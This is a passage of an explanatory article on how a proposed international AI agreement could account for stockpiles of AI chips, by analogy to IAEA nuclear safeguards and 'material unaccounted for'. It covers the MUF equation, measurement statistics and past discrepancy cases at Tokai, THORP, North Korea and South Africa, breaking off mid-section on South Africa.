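# Accounting for AI chip stockpiles by analogy to nuclear material unaccounted for

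## Why an AI agreement would need a count of chips

Chip accounting is a proposed method for checking whether states keep an agreement to limit AI development. Each state would declare how many advanced AI chips it holds and where they are, record every chip that arrives or leaves, and let inspectors compare the records with the chips they find. The method is modeled on nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked accounts of uranium and plutonium for more than half a century, and its inspectors call the difference between recorded and physical stock "material unaccounted for". Nobody runs such a system for chips, but researchers have worked out proposals in papers and draft treaties.

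### AI chips and where they come from

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, step by step, until the model predicts its training data well. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The institute wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The paper's draft treaty converts every other chip into "H100-equivalents", so that a mixed stock has a single total.

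Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At half its rated speed, one H100 chip would need about 6,400 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand of them would need about eight months, and 25,000 about three. This is why developers have trained the largest models, called frontier models, in large data centers, with thousands of chips wired together and running for months.

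Training also needs data and algorithms, but anyone who has a copy of either can make another and send it abroad over a network, leaving the original in place. A chip is a physical object, so if someone takes it, it is missing from where it was. Accounting depends on this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, lists further advantages of verifying computing power: large clusters are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips from a buyer, and inspectors can express what they find in numbers.

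The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in an AI chip, and probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process that most AI chips use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that those plants need to print the finest circuit patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. These figures come from the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which argue that such a chain would be fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. Inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips made with some of the same processes, because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for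 multiplying matrices. They could ignore nearly everything else the industry ships. According to The News International's *Global semiconductor market set to pass $1tn in 2026* (2026), the chips that bring in roughly half of the industry's revenue make up less than 0.2 percent of its shipments.

Chips are harder to track than uranium in one important way. Nuclear material is radioactive, so a detector at a border can pick it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules through hardware, points out that a chip gives off no such signal. A crate of servers looks like any other crate of electronics, so tracking chips depends more on paperwork.

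### What a restraint agreement would promise

A restraint agreement is a deal between states that limits AI development, for example by capping or pausing large training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues is one of the most detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which supports setting the limit so far below the size of data centers with tens of thousands of chips.

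Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a deal does not yet exist. AI companies have since begun discussing limits on themselves. OpenAI released data on the training of its models, and its chief scientist had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and hold at each one until they can better understand and monitor their systems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with similar data on Anthropic's models. Each company would make that commitment individually, but rival governments would want more than each other's word.

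An old argument for verification in arms control is that two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still race, because neither can see whether the other is holding back. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Scher and colleagues expect that, from the first day, China will assume the United States is hiding chips and the United States will assume the same of China.

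To settle such suspicions, the parties would need to know how many AI chips exist in the world, where they are and who is using them. The number comes first because without it, inspectors could visit every data center on a list and still not know whether the list was complete. The locations matter because, with present technology, inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing unless they can get to it. The users matter because a chip in a declared building can still run a forbidden training job, and its owner may be renting it to somebody else. A register of the chips used by the best-known laboratories would miss most of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of global AI computing power in 2025.

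How the chips are used is by far the hardest of these three facts to establish. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not today verify rules about the computations inside data centers, though they think five years of serious effort might change that. Counting chips is easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of a physical count as high, with less than a year of preparation. Inspectors would walk through a data center, check the chips' unique identifiers and confirm that none is missing. A count would therefore probably be among the first parts of an agreement to work, and for some time the parties might have to rely on it more than they would like.

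A serious objection is that chips are becoming a poorer measure of what a developer can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year, so the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same pace. For this reason, their draft agreement also restricts some AI research. In Anthropic's announcement, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and said that since June the company has recommended that regulators set their threshold for large developers at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the earlier figure, as IT之家 reported. A count is still useful, since McCandlish also called computing power an important foundation of AI research, but a number of missing chips that seemed harmless when the parties signed may not be harmless five years later. Harack and colleagues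 assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will learn to split one training run across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. The accounts would then have to cover small data centers too.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the inspectorate for the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency check. These checks are called safeguards. In outline, countries declare the type, quantity and location of their nuclear material and what they use it for, and the agency then verifies the declarations independently, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains.

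Checking a country's nuclear material resembles a financial audit. A plant keeps operating records, and its government sends accounting reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors compare the two, then verify the material itself and any changes in the stock since the last visit. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved something. Ad hoc inspections typically test a state's initial report, on which all later accounts rest. Routine inspections follow a schedule or come at short notice. If the IAEA finds a state's information and explanations inadequate, it can carry out a special inspection. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and performed more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

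The IAEA states in its glossary of safeguards terms that absolute assurance is impossible, and that it aims for credible assurance and a risk of early detection high enough to deter. The IAEA has no power of its own to punish a state, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that any "IAEA for AI" would face the same constraint.

Several proposals borrow from this system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the agency's mix of inspections, surveillance and accounting, and sets out a counterpart for computing power, with data center audits and tracking of critical components. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* matches a register of chips to nuclear material accounting, and electric power monitoring to the environmental samples that inspectors test for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Others are more cautious about the timetable. *Domestic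 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data center inspections as a long-term goal, and notes that the IAEA settled the model agreement for its treaty inspections only in the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration is *correct* if everything on it is there and in its declared use, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Safeguards use different methods to check each. An inspector can test correctness by visiting the places the state has named. Completeness is much harder to test, because the inspector has to rule out undeclared items in places the state hasn't named.

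For its first decades, the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites. According to a timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021), the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons program in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that states may accept or decline. Under the protocol, inspectors receive information about every stage of a country's nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste storage. They can also enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice and sometimes with two hours', and collect environmental samples outside the declared locations.

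Even with these powers, the agency often cannot settle for years whether a state has declared everything. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61 states that had also accepted the protocol, it could conclude this only for *declared* material. It had found nothing wrong with their accounts but was still looking for undeclared material and activities. These figures come from *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), an IAEA article reposted by the jobs site Energy Jobline.

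The same division would apply to any count of chips. If a state declared 100,000 chips and showed inspectors all of them, its declaration would be correct. But it might own 20,000 more in an undeclared building, and even a perfect count at the declared sites would not reveal them. Finding that building would depend on intelligence agencies, power meters, shipping records and whistleblowers.

A count can reveal the opposite case, in which chips are on the books but inspectors can't find them. Suppose a state's books show 100,000 AI chips and inspectors find 95,000. The shortfall alone doesn't show whether the state cheated, because it would be the same whatever the cause. The missing 5,000 chips may be in a secret data center, training a forbidden model. A private dealer may have smuggled them abroad against the government's wishes, or a company may have scrapped them and lost the paperwork.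 They may also never have arrived, if the first declaration counted an order that the supplier later canceled.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total, so even a 5 percent error in a large inventory could matter. A gap of 5,000 H100s would be more than 300 times the size of the largest cluster that their draft would leave unmonitored. Nuclear law has a strict rule for such gaps. Under the agreements that cover all of a state's nuclear material, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities for making nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to find a bomb to conclude that material was diverted. Whether a chip agreement could fairly adopt the same rule depends on how often chips go missing for ordinary reasons and whether inspectors could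 recognize those reasons.

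## How nuclear inspectors calculate material unaccounted for

Whenever a nuclear plant closes its books, some of the plutonium or uranium in the records is not in the building, and inspectors have to decide whether the gap is ordinary. At plants that handle powders and liquids, they use statistics to decide, though at the largest plants an ordinary gap can exceed the amount needed for several bombs. The rule for objects that inspectors can count is simpler and much stricter.

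### The equation

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives this equation for material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, meaning what the operator found at the last stocktaking. X is the sum of all increases since then, such as deliveries, imports and plutonium that a reactor has produced. Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments, measured waste and material that has decayed. PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there.

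Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. Its book inventory is then 105 kg. The operator stops work, measures everything and finds 104.2 kg, so MUF is 0.8 kg. If the operator had found 105.5 kg, MUF would have been −0.5 kg. Apparent gains like this do occur, because measurements err in both directions.

The closing physical inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so the next period opens with 104.2 kg, not 105 kg. The missing 0.8 kg drops out of the current account once the operator has reported it. Inspectors therefore also keep a running total, the cumulative MUF. Without it, a plant could lose a little material every year and no single year's account would show the combined loss.

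### Material balance areas and shipments

Inspectors close a separate account for each material balance area, which is a site, or part of a site, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take stock of what is inside. Small areas help to locate a loss. If 5 kg goes missing from a plant divided into three areas, inspectors know which area to search instead of having to search the whole plant. Smaller areas also require more measurement, because each transfer between them must be measured and recorded in both accounts. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. A single "catch-all" area can cover many scattered places that each hold only a small amount of material.

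Material that moves between two areas appears in two sets of books, which may disagree. In an example from the IAEA, the shipper's value for a drum of uranium oxide is 100 kg, but the receiver measures 95 kg. The shipper-receiver difference is then 5 kg, where a positive number means a loss. The receiver records it in the accounts as a separate adjustment, and inspectors test it independently of MUF. One of the plants could have measured badly, someone could have removed material in transit, or the shipper could have overstated the shipment to hide an earlier theft from its own plant. The IAEA matches states' reported shipments with their reported receipts and sends states the results twice a year.

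### Why the gap is rarely zero

An operator cannot count the plutonium in a tank of solution, so staff measure the solution's volume and multiply it by the plutonium concentration that a laboratory finds in a small sample. Sampling and measurement both add some error. The sample may not represent the whole tank, an instrument may be slightly miscalibrated, and a radiation counter that runs for only a few minutes gives a somewhat different result each time.

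Some material also stays where it is hard to measure. Powder collects in filters and in the corners of equipment, and plutonium plates onto the inner walls of pipes. Inspectors call this hold-up. Cleaning recovers part of it, but some comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. Until then the operator has to estimate it with a model, which is less certain than an ordinary measurement. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, points out that hold-up can accumulate year after year, so that MUF grows even though nobody has taken anything.

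Plutonium in waste is also hard to measure. A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, but some plutonium stays behind in sludge and pieces of metal cladding. The IAEA expects a 25 percent error in closing the balance at a site that stores only waste, compared with 4 percent for scrap. Radioactive decay also reduces the amount of plutonium. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so nearly 5 percent of that isotope decays each year, and an operator who forgot to subtract this would report the decayed material as missing.

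### Combining the errors

Inspectors need to know how large a gap measurement error alone would typically produce. The answer is sigma-MUF, the standard deviation of MUF. If the errors in the four terms of the equation are independent of one another, their squares add up:

sigma-MUF = √(σ²(PB) + σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + σ²(PE))

Suppose the small plant's standard errors are 0.3 kg for the opening stock, 0.4 kg for receipts, 0.35 kg for shipments and 0.3 kg for the closing stock. The squares add up to about 0.46, and the square root gives a combined standard error, or sigma, of 0.68 kg. The gap of 0.8 kg is about 1.2 sigma. Measurement error alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about one time in eight, so the inspectors have little reason for suspicion.

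Squares appear in the formula because independent errors partly cancel, but errors that repeat across measurements add up, which matters a great deal in a large plant. If 8,000 kg of plutonium passes through in 100 batches of 80 kg, a 1 percent error on each batch is 0.8 kg. If the errors are random, some batches are measured too high and others too low, and the total is off by only 8 kg. If the same faulty calibration affects every batch, the total is off by 80 kg. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not this systematic error. Operators can estimate systematic error by measuring standards of known content, but part of it always remains unknown.

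Sigma-MUF covers only measurement error, not mistakes such as a clerk writing 53 for 35. A gap far larger than sigma-MUF may therefore have an innocent cause.

### Where to set the alarm

Once inspectors have sigma-MUF, they run a standard statistical test. They assume that nothing is missing and reject that assumption only if the measured MUF exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, in which inspectors conclude that material is missing when it isn't, but makes them more likely to miss real losses.

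At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent gives a sigma-MUF of 80 kg. If the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of periods, they must set the threshold at 1.645 sigma, or 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. To trigger the alarm with 95 percent probability, the loss must be another 1.645 sigma higher, for a total of 3.29 sigma, or 263 kg.

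The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out, so 263 kg is about 33 times that amount. If someone removed 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

A different threshold moves the errors around without removing them. For the same plant, with sigma-MUF at 80 kg, the choices look like this:

| False-alarm rate | Alarm threshold | Loss that triggers the alarm 95% of the time | Chance of detecting a 100 kg loss |
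|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 103 kg | 234 kg | 49% |
| 5% | 132 kg | 263 kg | 35% |
| 1% | 186 kg | 318 kg | 14% |
| 0.1% | 247 kg | 379 kg | 3% |

In the previous edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2002) gave 5 percent or less as the usual false-alarm rate. The 2022 edition mentions 1 percent as an example. A low rate is practical because the agency's staff must investigate each alarm, and a 5 percent rate would produce about five false alarms in a hundred accounts. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the agency is too reluctant to accept false alarms. He compares the problem to airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when most people came to accept occasional false alarms in exchange for a sensitive search. The comparison has limits, because a false alarm at an airport delays a passenger by a few minutes, while one about plutonium amounts to suspecting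 a government of building a bomb.

The calculation depends on the 1 percent figure, which the IAEA lists as the expected uncertainty in closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. It lists 0.5 percent for plants that make plutonium fuel and 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment. The agency set these values in the 1970s, from operating experience, as what each type of plant should achieve under normal conditions, so an individual plant may do better or worse. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, puts the typical gap at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 percent of the material that passes through. At 0.5 percent, sigma-MUF in the example would fall to 40 kg, and a loss would still have to reach 132 kg, or 16 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm.

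Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made essentially this calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. According to Lyman, Miller multiplied 3.29 by the 1 percent error and by the plutonium handled between stocktakings, and got 246 kg. The IAEA once used the same formula to set its "accountancy verification goal", which reflected what measurements at a given plant could detect. By 1991 the term had disappeared from the agency's criteria. Some observers saw this as a move to tighter standards, while Lyman suspects that it hid how poor the measurements were. Others were more confident than Miller at the time. J. E. Lovett argued in a symposium published by the American Physical Society (1990) that international safeguards for reprocessing can be effective.

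### How much material, and how soon

To decide which losses matter, inspectors use the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 percent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, because the material would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb.

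The IAEA also has goals for how quickly it should detect a loss. In 2002, it aimed to detect a sudden diversion of one significant quantity within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. Longer times could apply in a state where the agency had concluded that no undeclared material existed. The goals are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The agency estimates that this would take seven to ten days for metal, one to three weeks for pure oxides and other compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

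Cochran, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, considers these goals much too lenient. The council had argued for cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, which would put plutonium at 1 kg. It estimates that a state with little technical skill needs 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb and a highly skilled one needs 3 kg, while a one-kiloton bomb requires 1 to 3 kg.

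The IAEA's definition partly answers this criticism. A significant quantity includes material unavoidably lost in conversion and machining, and the agency warns against confusing it with the smaller amount in a finished weapon. These losses justify the 8 kg figure fairly well for a beginner, who would start with 8 kg, lose 2 kg and have the 6 kg that Cochran thinks necessary, but poorly for a skilled state, which would have to lose more plutonium than it put into the bomb. The agency's other defense is that the numbers were never meant to be strict requirements. Cochran reports that an expert advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. That answers the charge that the agency has broken a rule, but it doesn't show that 8 kg is the right number.

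Cochran also objects to the time goals. He accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, because in 1945 the laboratory at Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But with a detection goal of one month, a state could finish its bomb parts before the inspectors noticed anything. Even detection within ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy, since the inspectors must report to the agency's board and the board to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's estimates assume a worst case, in which the state has already built its secret workshops, practiced on dummy parts and finished everything else in the weapon, so in most states the real delay would be longer. Cochran's objection is strongest where a state has prepared for years, which is also the case that worries inspectors most.

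Lowering the significant quantity would not improve the measurements, so better detection has to come from other methods. In the example plant, a loss would still need to reach 263 kg for a 95 percent chance of an alarm, but inspectors would call it 263 significant quantities instead of 33.

### Closing the books more often

Closing the balance more often can reveal smaller losses. If the example plant did this every week, about 154 kg would pass through in each period. A 1 percent error would be 1.5 kg, so a sudden loss of 5 kg would trigger the alarm 95 percent of the time. Miller likewise found that weekly balances could reveal the abrupt removal of one significant quantity from a large plant.

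In practice the gain is smaller, because the calculation includes only the error in measuring the material passing through. Each balance also includes errors in measuring the opening and closing stock, which don't shrink when the period gets shorter. More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. At a rate of 5 percent per balance, a single plant with weekly balances would have two or three a year. According to Lyman, taking stock of a large plant requires about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so a plant that did it weekly would have no time to operate.

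Operators use "near real time accountancy" to track material without stopping the plant. They estimate how much is in each tank and machine, and how uncertain each estimate is, and inspectors receive the data almost at once. The method's accuracy depends on these estimates. Lyman doubts that it has worked as well as promised, since a British plant was supposedly using it when a large leak went unnoticed for months.

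### Losses spread over many periods

A careful thief would take a little at a time. If someone removed 1 kg of plutonium a week from the example plant, the weekly gap would be well under one sigma, so a single balance would probably show nothing unusual. After a year, though, 52 kg would be gone, which is more than six significant quantities.

The cumulative MUF exists to catch this. When inspectors add up two successive periods, the stocktaking in the middle cancels out, because it closes the first account and opens the second:

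MUF₁ + MUF₂ = PB + (X₁ + X₂) − (Y₁ + Y₂) − PE₂

If the operator measured the inventory between the two periods too low, the first period shows a loss and the second an equal gain. A real loss is not followed by a gain, so it stays in the total. Random errors in the weekly flow also tend to cancel. Over 52 weeks they would add up to about 11 kg, and a loss of 52 kg would stand out at nearly five sigma. But if a calibration is wrong by the same amount all year, the error adds up to 80 kg, which would hide the 52 kg loss. The running total is therefore a good test for slow theft only where the operator has systematic error under control.

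The IAEA looks at total MUF and at trends, both in MUF and in the smaller entries that an operator could use to adjust it. The operator supplies every term in the MUF equation, so false entries can hide a theft. An operator who steals 5 kg and then reports an extra 5 kg of waste will have a MUF of zero, as will one who steals from a can and goes on reporting it as full.

Inspectors guard against this by measuring a random sample of containers themselves. They compare their results with the operator's values and project the differences onto the whole stock. They can then recalculate MUF from their own figures. The sample size depends on the desired probability of picking at least one falsified item, which the agency commonly sets at 20, 50 or 90 percent.

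### Seals and cameras

Remeasuring everything at each visit would take too long, so inspectors put seals on material they have already checked. Some seals are simple wire loops with a unique number and unique markings. Others contain a battery and a fiber-optic cable, and record each time someone opens or closes them. If a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement of the material behind it. The same value then enters both the opening and closing inventories, so any error in it cancels out of the calculation.

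During a stocktaking, cameras help ensure that nobody moves a container between rooms so that inspectors count it twice. A plant could also borrow material from another site to hide a shortfall during an inspection. To guard against this, the agency can inspect several plants at the same time or arrive at short notice.

When a seal breaks or a camera goes dark, inspectors measure the material again. Neither event proves that anything is missing, since seals can break by accident and operators sometimes have to remove them in an emergency. Seals and cameras reduce how often inspectors need to remeasure, but the IAEA still treats material accounting as the fundamental safeguard and uses the other methods to support it.

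### The rule for items

Much of the world's nuclear material is held as discrete items rather than in bulk. Most reactors and fuel stores keep it in fuel assemblies, bundles of sealed rods that stay intact for as long as they are on the site. Inspectors can count these items, so measurement error no longer explains a gap. Under the IAEA's rule, MUF should be zero in an area that holds only items, and inspectors should investigate any other value as a sign of a problem. *Material Unaccounted for*, a reference page from the US Department of Energy, repeats this rule and gives accounting mistakes as an example of such a problem. Both bodies expect a nonzero MUF in bulk areas. The IAEA does not apply its statistical test of MUF to items.

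Suppose a storage site's records list 200 spent fuel assemblies and inspectors find 198. By Lyman's figures, two assemblies from a common type of power reactor contain roughly one significant quantity (8 kg) of plutonium, and a simple count shows that they are missing. If the operator had first dissolved them in the example plant, the missing 8 kg would be a tenth of one sigma.

A count alone would not reveal that an operator had replaced a fuel assembly with a dummy, so inspectors also read the identification numbers, check that nobody has opened the items, and test whether they give off the expected radiation.

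AI chips are items in this sense. If a data center has 10,000 chips on its books and inspectors find 9,990, somebody has to explain the missing ten, because measurement error can't account for them. A plutonium inspector can use sigma-MUF to work out how large a gap measurement error alone is likely to produce. No such formula exists for gaps caused by lost paperwork, theft or scrapped equipment, so chip inspectors would have to rely on experience of how chips go missing to judge whether ten in 10,000 is unusual.

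## Missing material in past inspections and what it turned out to be

Nuclear and weapons inspectors have decades of experience with gaps in accounts. Some gaps turned out to be waste that nobody had measured properly, and one exposed a false declaration by a state that later tested a nuclear bomb. Governments mistook a gap in Iraq's accounts for hidden weapons and went to war partly because of it.

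### Plutonium in the waste at Tokai

On January 28, 2003, Japan's government announced that a reprocessing plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo, had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have (*Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, The Japan Times, 2003). The plant had separated about 6,900 kg in that time, so the shortfall was roughly 3 percent. That was nearly 26 significant quantities, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that enough plutonium for 25 bombs was missing. The government denied that anyone had taken it.

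The 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference that had built up over 25 years. The shippers' figure came from computer models of how much plutonium the power reactors had produced in their fuel. Tokai's staff measured the plutonium only after they had dissolved the fuel and filtered the solution. The difference therefore included errors in the models and any plutonium that never reached the measuring tank.

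Two months later the science ministry (MEXT) published an explanation worked out with the IAEA and the plant's operator. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003) traces 106 kg to the tanks for highly radioactive liquid waste. That plutonium was in undissolved residue that staff had washed off the filters and that had bypassed the measuring tank. Another 29 kg had decayed while the fuel was in storage, a loss that the accounts had included only since 1994. A further 12 kg was stuck to pieces of metal cladding, where staff found it with a neutron detector that the operator had developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

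That left 59 kg, or 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed. The ministry considered this reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA agreed. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and nobody traced it to a particular place. The IAEA therefore also relied on cameras, seals and inspections for its confidence that nobody had diverted plutonium.

The discrepancy took years to explain. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the waste until 1996. In 1998 it told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. The operator then improved its analysis methods while the plant was shut down. MEXT conceded in 2003 that the correction had taken too long.

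*PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, reports a similar, earlier case at Tokai, where officials admitted finding 154 pounds (70 kg) of missing plutonium as dust in 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. A spokesman said the operator had never expected so much to get stuck in the production line.

### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in northwest England, lost a comparable amount of plutonium in under a year. On April 20, 2005, a camera inspection found 83,000 liters of dissolved spent fuel on the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. None of it had escaped the cell. DOE's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that the liquid contained about 19 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and fission products. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler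 and safer nuclear sector* gives 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 significant quantities.

The plant's accounts had shown the loss before the camera inspection. The shipper-receiver difference was normally within 0.45 percent. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the difference for a batch of fuel processed in July and August 2004 was 0.59 percent, which caused little concern. On March 17, 2005, the accountants found a difference of 3 percent for a later batch. An independent check gave the same result, but staff blamed the complexity of the calculation and kept the plant running. In mid-April the final figures for two other batches were 3.9 and 9 percent, and managers ordered the camera inspection.

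The leak went on for about nine months, and in the last month the accounts clearly showed that something was wrong. There had been physical evidence too. A sample taken from the floor of the cell in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per liter, but a computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result and nobody entered it until after the leak was discovered. The instrument that measured the liquid level had given more than 100 alarms in eight months, and operators had stopped taking it seriously. Staff told investigators they had thought a loss this large had to be a paperwork mistake, because they did not believe that such a new and well-built plant could leak.

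The pipe broke partly because the operators had wanted to account for the material more accurately. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) explains that from 1996 staff stirred the measuring tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this improved the measurements. The tanks hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh them, and years of extra shaking from the stirring cracked a feed pipe.

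This leak made Lyman doubt near-real-time accountancy. Burrows and colleagues confirm that the plant's control system had recorded growing differences between the liquid leaving one tank and the liquid arriving in the next, but operators did not routinely look at those records. The differences also became noticeable only once the leak was large. The same habits would have helped a thief, because staff who were sure the paperwork was wrong would have had no reason to look for one.

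### North Korea's first declaration

Tokai and THORP had kept accounts under inspection from the start, but when a state first accepts inspections, its baseline declaration covers years without inspectors. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. That May it declared a nearly complete "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was a reprocessing plant. The IAEA told the UN Security Council that North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium there in 1990. The declared quantity was about 90 grams, all of which North Korea said came from a single run with damaged fuel rods.

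Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the same process. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single run should have the same mix, but these samples did not match. The inspectors could also date the work. Reprocessing removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays at a known rate, so the amount present shows when someone separated the plutonium. The samples indicated at least three runs, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says the mismatch suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

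North Korea's gap was the reverse of the one at Tokai, because the physical evidence pointed to more material than the books contained. The samples could show that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much plutonium North Korea had left out. American intelligence agencies later thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding more waste. North Korea (DPRK) refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported the "significant inconsistencies" to the Security Council. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how long each rod had been inside. That information would have been the best remaining evidence of past production. A year later the government called the inconsistencies a "deliberate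 fabrication" by the agency's staff (DPRK 1995).

Inspectors found the discrepancy within months, but more than three decades later nobody outside North Korea knows its size. Laura Rockwood, a former legal official at the IAEA, told NK News that the agency had caught the country under-reporting its reprocessing. The isotope evidence supports this, and North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, removed most doubt about what the plutonium was for. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA reported in September 2022 that it had had no access to the country's main nuclear site since April 2009.

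### South Africa's first declaration

South Africa looked at least as suspicious. It had run an enrichment plant for years without international inspections before it joined the treaty in July 1991. It signed its safeguards agreement that September, and four days later the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the country's inventory was complete. The result was the IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations* (1992).

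The inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the closed plant could have produced and compare that with the stock South Africa had declared. At first, the uranium-235 that had gone into the plant did not match the amounts recorded in its products and depleted waste. The shortfall could have meant a hidden stock of bomb material, or it could have come from small errors in measuring a large tonnage of waste.

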